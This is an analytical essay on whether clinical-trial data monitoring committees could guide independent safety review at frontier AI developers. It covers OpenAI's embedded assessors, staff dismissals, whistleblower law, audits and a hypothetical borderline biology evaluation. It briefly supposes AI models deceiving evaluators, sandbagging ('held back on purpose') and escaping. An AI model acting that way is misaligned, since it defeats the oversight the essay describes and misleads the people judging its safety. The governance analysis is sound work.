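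If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company and can then go to executives and the SSC. It can also take a concern directly to the SSC. OpenAI will give the SSC Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This partly resembles the AstraZeneca trial, where NIAID saw the complaint as soon as the company did. However, NIAID is a government agency, while most of the SSC's members also sit on OpenAI's board.

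Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will read secret material, but it gives the company some control over who assesses it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out programme rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

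*The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work, though he welcomed the help. FDA would not want someone with that relationship to a sponsor on a DMC. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but it is weaker evidence for outsiders than an assessment written for them.

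OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms don't allow OpenAI to request removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and both assessors can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often accept such a delay because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers.

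Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found serious deception in a model and OpenAI then cancelled the release, the public might never see the finding, although the SSC would.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. If Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to do so and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account that Apollo can't verify out of the report.

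GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear ways to escalate a concern. OpenAI's pilots at least partly meet the recommendation on escalation. But they are temporary, and a six-week visit could easily miss a problem that appears after it ends.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees may be the only people who know that reviewers disagreed, so what happens to those who talk to outsiders affects what outsiders can learn. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced the embedded assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

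The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

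The two accounts don't fully contradict each other. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and enforcing that rule, even in good faith, can frighten other employees into silence. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, because there is no public information about what the researchers shared, what METR was already entitled to see, or how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

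OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier angered management by sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns had led to his dismissal.

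Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. After *Vox* reported this, the company released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's stock.

### What the law protects

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. This protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most people who test models or sit on a body like the SAG. They need reasonable grounds for their concern but don't have to prove it.

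Under this law, employees can make protected reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include METR, other private evaluators or journalists, so a researcher who described a danger to METR without permission might have no protection under the law. Outside assessors aren't employees, so they would have to rely mainly on their contracts for protection.

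Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its response, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every three months. Concerns can therefore reach the board without the chief executive passing them on.

The EU's protection is broader. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former workers as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger. However, an engineer in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it. And if management overrules a reviewer's good advice, the reviewer may have no breach of the law to report.

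## Which trial features could protect judgments inside a developer

A reviewer whom management overrules needs protection that was in place before the dispute began. The rules for data monitoring committees (DMCs) might supply some of it, if three things are true:

1. People with a stake in releasing a model tend to read ambiguous evidence leniently.
2. The features of a DMC reduce that tendency in clinical trials.
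3. The same features would work in the same way inside an AI developer.

### Whether a stake in the release makes people lenient

Some evidence from medicine supports blinding reviewers and limiting their industry ties. Assessors who knew which patients had received a treatment judged it more favourably than blinded assessors did, and FDA panel members with industry ties voted for Vioxx far more often than members without them. But none of these people were reviewing the safety of their own employer's product.

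The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts on its behalf. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

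The surveys show that giving employees a duty to someone outside the company doesn't free them from pressure from their managers. They didn't measure how often that pressure led to mistakes, and an employee under pressure can still refuse to approve a part.

Anthropic has described a similar incentive in its own rules. Until February 2026, a model that reached a higher capability threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic's admission was about the incentive and did not extend to any particular finding. OpenAI had the same kind of incentive in 2026 and still declared that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold.

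So the premise is probably true as a tendency, but nobody has measured how strong that tendency is at AI developers. It also matters only when the evidence is open to interpretation, such as a vague answer about laboratory work, rather than clear, such as a working cyberattack.

### How well trial committees work

Snowdon, Elbourne and colleagues (2015) point out in *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* that researchers have seldom been able to study DMCs because the committees meet in private. They name the case studies of the British DAMOCLES project as an important exception. That project, which also produced the 2005 charter template, reviewed the literature on DMCs and interviewed experienced members. Its reviews describe how committees work and how much their practices vary, but don't test whether an independent committee makes better decisions than a sponsor's own staff.

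In late 2014, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a public-private partnership, surveyed 143 people who serve on DMCs or organise them, including 76 members. It then held focus groups with 42 people. CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015) presents the results. Members said they had not felt pressure to make a particular decision and had never suffered for one. They said that any pressure came from other members, and that sponsors accepted their recommendations.

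These answers look much better than those of Boeing's employees, but the two surveys asked different people different questions. CTTI let recipients forward its survey and doesn't know how many people saw the invitation, so it can't calculate a response rate. Members whom sponsors had stopped inviting onto committees may have been less likely to hear about the survey. A member can also be biased without feeling any pressure.

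The acceptance rate is high partly because most recommendations are to continue the trial unchanged. If 100 meetings produced 95 such recommendations and five to stop or change a trial, a sponsor could reject two of those five and still accept 98% of the advice.

Some regulators and ethics board members in the focus groups thought sponsors overused DMCs, since the committees rarely cause a change in a trial. Changes could be rare either because many committees are unnecessary, or because most trials are reasonably safe and a committee is valuable in the few that aren't.

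People with long experience of DMCs have found plenty to criticise. Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017), in *Data monitoring committees*, report the views of a panel of experts from universities, industry, the National Institutes of Health and FDA. The panel's main complaints were these:

- **Training.** In one survey, only 8% of members had received any training in how a DMC works.
- **Legal risk.** Some sponsors' contracts left members exposed to lawsuits, or even required members to indemnify the sponsor.
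- **Contracts.** Many companies hired members under the contracts they used for product consultants, although a DMC member has a different job.
- **Charters.** These had become longer and more legalistic. Some limited the number of meetings or confined the committee to safety data.
- **Statisticians.** An organisation that manages a trial's data and also prepares the DMC's reports can lose work if the trial stops.

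The panel considered independence essential. Its members had served on DMCs for hundreds of trials, so their opinion deserves weight, though it comes from people who do this work. Eight drug and device companies funded the meeting through registration fees.

Real charters also differ from the ideal. For *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) requested the charters of 18 COVID-19 trials and received four. They eventually collected 13, including three from court records. All 13 made the committee advisory only, and just three required the sponsor or the trial's leaders to respond to its advice by a deadline. One commercial charter limited members to masked data and gave them no way to ask for more. A publicly funded trial had its own lead investigators prepare the statistical report.

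Only two of the 13 charters covered disputes between the committee and the people running the trial. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other let the committee disband, but barred its members from announcing what they had recommended. The sample is too small and mixed to show how common any of these rules are, but the charters vary enough that a developer has no single DMC charter to copy.

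None of this research isolates the effect of independence, and no other study appears to. Comparing trials that have a DMC with trials that don't would be misleading, because sponsors tend to appoint committees for the riskiest trials. A better study would give the same interim results to outsiders and to the sponsor's employees, then check both groups' decisions against the final results. A developer could run a similar study by removing the models' names from old test reports, giving the reports to its own staff and to outside experts, and comparing how often each group found a danger.

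Some features have better evidence than others. Some trials have had blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients, and the false-positive rate from repeated looks at the data can be calculated from probability theory. A developer should consider each feature separately, since good evidence for blinded grading doesn't show that outside members make better decisions.

### What changes inside a developer

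A developer usually lacks the randomised comparison and agreed outcome that a typical data monitoring committee (DMC) relies on, but some DMCs also work without a control group. Cytel's *The FDA's New Draft Guidance on DMCs* (2024) describes committees in Phase 1 trials, which are usually a drug's first tests in people. These trials may not be randomised, and the committee may see exactly what the study team sees. The committee gives an independent opinion on whether it is safe to go on to the next group of patients, which resembles deciding whether a developer can safely train a larger model. Cytel sells services to DMCs and so has a reason to favour their wider use, but its description shows that a committee's judgment can be useful even when the study team has the same information.

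A stopping rule doesn't always need a comparison between groups. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is a trial protocol for patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. It schedules a review after 80 patients and ends the trial at that point if fewer than half of the experimental group undergo the complete operation. A developer's warning score works in much the same way, except that surgeons can tell whether an operation took place more easily than graders can tell whether an answer would help a novice make a weapon.

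A developer reviews a series of models, and its judgments build on one another. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, for example, it reused the safeguards it had described for the original model. If an earlier judgment was too lenient, later ones can repeat the mistake. A trial's final results often show whether the monitoring committee's earlier judgment was sound, but the absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove that any of the developer's judgments was right.

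Cytel notes that DMCs overseeing a drug's whole development programme are better at detecting rare harms, because they see several trials at once. A standing committee at a developer could likewise notice a gradual change that no single report reveals. But its members would work with the same company for years and might come to depend on the fees. They would also be busy, as major model releases are about 110 days apart, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

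Some of CTTI's focus group participants said DMCs don't meet quickly enough to catch serious safety events. If a run became dangerous before a model's release, a developer's staff would likewise have to stop it themselves and leave to the committee only the judgments that can wait a few days.

A developer is also less justified than a DMC in waiting for a worrying pattern to become clearer. Trial participants have agreed to some risk and can leave, unlike the people an escaped model might harm.

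**Security.** Outsiders who see unreleased models could leak secrets or become targets for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outside auditors work on company premises or company devices, and that only some of them see the most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues suggest similar controls. A committee judging a test would need the transcripts and the test conditions, but not the model's weights, which a thief would probably want most. But transcripts containing answers about biological weapons are dangerous in themselves, so the developer would have to choose members who understand the biology and can pass a security check.

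If a drug company stops a trial because patients are dying, a rival's trial of another drug doesn't make that decision wrong. But an AI developer can argue that delaying its model would only give the lead to a less careful company. Williams and Freund consider this a real problem, and data monitoring committees have no experience solving it.

A developer could keep competition out of the committee's review by asking the committee to decide only whether the evidence shows a danger and whether the safeguards are adequate. The board would then decide whether competition justifies going ahead anyway. The board's decision would be no easier, but executives could not use a competitor's plans to argue that a test result is less serious than it looks. This arrangement would also weaken the incentive that Anthropic described, because the people who declare that a model has reached a threshold would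 not be the ones paying for the safeguards.

FDA's power over drugs makes sponsors wary of rejecting a DMC's advice, but no US regulator has that power over AI models. Brundage and colleagues propose that insurers and government purchasers demand independent audits. That would give a developer a commercial reason to listen to reviewers, but a developer can do without a particular insurer or customer more easily than a drug maker can do without FDA approval.

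Blinded grading and outside judgment carry over fairly well despite these differences. Confidentiality is less useful at a developer, fixed dates are harder to keep, and advice needs stronger rules to support it without a regulator's oversight.

### Audits, ethics boards and compliance reviews

Most proposals for independent oversight of AI developers borrow from company auditing instead of clinical trials. They answer different questions from a DMC.

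| Proposal | Main question | Who answers it | Who receives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC-style committee | What does this evidence show, and should the company go ahead? | Outside experts | The decision-maker |
| Internal audit | Do the company's risk controls work? | A team independent of senior management | The board |
| Ethics board | Depends on its charter; can include whether to release a model | Employees or outsiders | Management or the board |
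| Compliance review | Has the company followed its safety framework? | An outside reviewer | The company, and possibly the public |
| Frontier AI audit | Are the company's safety claims true, and do its practices meet good standards? | Outside auditors | The board and executives, sometimes regulators, with a summary for the public |

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for a team that checks a company's risk management and reports directly to the board. Directors would then depend less on what executives tell them, and employees would have somewhere to report concerns. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls in other industries, though this link may exist partly because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He also warns that senior management can capture the team, that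 audits slow work down, and that the results depend on whether individual auditors can spot a bad practice.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that an employee lead the audit team and bring in outside specialists. They expect audits of a company's decision-making to stay valid for longer than tests of a model, because decision-making rules change less often than models do. Auditors could therefore check once a year whether a review committee received complete reports and whether management responded to the committee, while the committee judges each new model.

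Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone isn't independent enough for outsiders to rely on. They want outside auditors with access to confidential information, and lead auditors who hold no stock in the company. But outsiders can lose their independence too. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. AI evaluators have another reason to be cautious, since a developer can refuse them access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues would like auditors' pay not to depend on the company, and to come perhaps from insurers or an industry levy. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each works.

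*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes a narrower review, in which outsiders check only whether a company has followed its own rules. That is easier to judge than whether the rules are good enough, but a company could pass by following weak rules. It could also pass after its chief executive ignored good advice, if its framework allows that.

Ethics boards come closest to DMCs because they can judge particular releases. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares boards inside and outside a company. An inside board gets information more easily, but management can disband it. An outside board can have a contract that makes its decisions binding, as Meta's Oversight Board does for decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Even then, a company that ignores the board faces only the legal consequences of breaking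 the contract.

Schuett and colleagues also recommend that a company be unable to remove members because of what they decide. Neither OpenAI's rules for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor FDA's 2024 draft guidance includes this protection. Such a clause would be easy to write, although a company might still find another excuse to dismiss someone.

A charter can't guarantee that a company will keep its review body or consult it. Google closed an outside advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the members. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned because the company had announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the dispute but also removed most of the critics from the board.

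Developers already pay for or allow some outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. The company still judges what the evidence as a whole means. A committee modeled on a data monitoring committee would give outsiders a part in that judgment, which more testing alone would not do.

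A developer that won't admit outsiders could still keep employees from judging their own work. Fleming and colleagues describe a standing committee at Merck's research laboratories that monitors early trials that have no DMC. Its members are Merck employees, but they don't lead the trials they review. A developer could similarly exclude anyone who had trained the model or would be responsible for selling it. This protection is weaker than using outsiders because the reviewers would still own stock and depend on the same executives.

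### What each feature would cost

The table compares eight features. The "nearest present equivalent" is the closest arrangement that OpenAI or Anthropic has made public. SSC stands for the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, and LTBT for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Feature | Pressure it removes | What it needs | Nearest present equivalent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
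| Outside members without financial ties | Fear of losing pay, stock value or promotion | Qualified people, and a waiting period before they can take a job at the company | LTBT trustees; the SSC's chair | Fees, security checks and time to learn about the model |
| Blinded grading | The wish for a convenient score | A coordinator, a written definition and a complete list of runs | None in the published rules | Extra graders and perhaps a few days |
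| Access to transcripts | Dependence on a favourable summary | Secure devices and time to read | METR's staff at Anthropic; embedded assessors at OpenAI | A higher risk of leaks |
| Judgment before product executives see the scores | Lobbying over how to interpret them | An exception for urgent danger | None in the published rules | A risk that someone hears of a problem too late |
| Written answers to advice | The ease of ignoring it | A deadline and an executive who signs | OpenAI's published reasons for major releases, which can omit the advice | Executives' time, and documents that a court may read |
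| Fixed review triggers and numbers of runs | Launch deadlines and testing until the model passes | Triggers that keep up with training | The intervals between Anthropic's Risk Reports | Some reviews that turn out to be unnecessary |
| Fixed terms, with no removal for a judgment | Fear of replacement | A charter that management can't change alone | The duty to tell California's attorney general about changes to the SSC's authority | A poor reviewer may stay longer |
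| A second recipient outside the company | The company's control over who hears of a disagreement | Someone with security clearance and no stake in the release | Reports to the EU AI Office, which need not mention dissent | Less candid discussion and a higher risk of leaks |

Blinded grading and a fixed number of runs are the easiest to justify because the evidence for them is strongest, they don't require the company to give up any power, and one team could adopt them for its next test. Outside members would require more from the company, and the evidence for them is weaker. They would be most useful for questions that no grading procedure can answer, such as whether 72 useful answers out of 120 amount to substantial help with a weapon.

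Some features do little on their own. An outside expert who sees only a summary can't challenge it, and a chief executive's written answer won't change much if nobody with power reads it. Outside experts could also be hard to find. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports on interviews with 22 DMC members, many of whom described recruitment as somewhat exclusive. Most had learned the job by doing it. AI has a much smaller pool of experts, so a few people could end up reviewing every developer.

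### An ambiguous result a week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model next Monday, and two of its biologists finish grading the model's 120-question test today. The model reaches the warning level if at least 72 answers are useful. The biologists agree that 70 are useful and 47 are not, but they disagree about the other three. If each disputed answer independently has a 50% chance of being useful, the model has a 50% chance of reaching the warning level. The company would then need a better filter for biology questions, which would take three weeks to build.

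Under rules like OpenAI's present ones, the week could go like this:

- **Monday:** The head of the testing team counts an answer as useful only if both graders agree. This is a reasonable convention, but nobody wrote it down before the test. The score is 70.
- **Tuesday:** The SAG receives a Capabilities Report with a score below the warning level. If the report mentions the three disputed answers, the group can ask for another opinion. If it doesn't, the group has no particular reason to ask.
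- **Thursday:** Two members are uneasy about a score so close to the line and want to wait. The chair decides that the group will recommend release, and the chief executive agrees.
- **Next Monday:** The company launches the model and reports that it did not reach the threshold.

Nobody has lied or broken a rule. The same rules also allowed a more cautious result. The SAG could have asked for a third grader or treated the model as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out, and the SSC could have stopped the release if it had known about the disputed answers. But each of these steps depends on someone choosing to look more closely a few days before a launch.

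Now suppose the company had agreed to a DMC-style charter three months earlier, before anyone had tested the model. It has five reviewers, three of them from outside the company, and these rules:

- A third grader, who doesn't know which model wrote an answer or what the total is, settles every disagreement.
- The reviewers receive the transcripts as soon as grading ends. Security staff see them too, but the launch team does not.
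- If the score is within three answers of the warning level, the reviewers meet within two days.
- The company can't release the model until the chief executive has answered their advice in writing. If the chief executive rejects it, the SSC decides, and the company tells a named government institute about the disagreement.

The last rule has a precedent in the bowel cancer trial, whose leaders must tell the ethics committee when they don't follow the DMC's advice.

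On Tuesday the third person grading the disputed answers finds two of them useful, so the score is 72. The reviewers meet on Wednesday, first in private, as Fleming and colleagues recommend, so they can form a view before the company's staff explain theirs. One reviewer, a virologist, thinks both answers only repeat what is in textbooks. Another points out that the answers fill a gap between steps the model explained well elsewhere. The reviewers then call in the testers and learn that the model had only one attempt at each question, so a persistent user might get more out of it.

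The reviewers advise the company either to wait for the filter or to launch on time with all questions about laboratory biology blocked. The chief executive objects in writing that a competitor will release a similar model on Friday. Under the charter, the reviewers can't consider that argument, so the SSC has to. It reads the two answers, the virologist's doubts and the chief executive's letter, and chooses the three-week delay.

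If the model would have earned $5 million a day, the delay costs the company $105 million in sales. The delay may achieve nothing, because the virologist may be right. The charter also provides no way to tell whether the model held back on purpose, and it doesn't define how much help is too much. But it does ensure that people who don't work for the company read the disputed answers before launch.

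If the third grader had found only one of the three answers useful, the score would have been 71. The reviewers would still have met on Wednesday, because 71 is within three answers of the warning level. They might have asked for a second attempt at some of the questions, or advised the company to go ahead, in which case it could still have launched the model on Monday.
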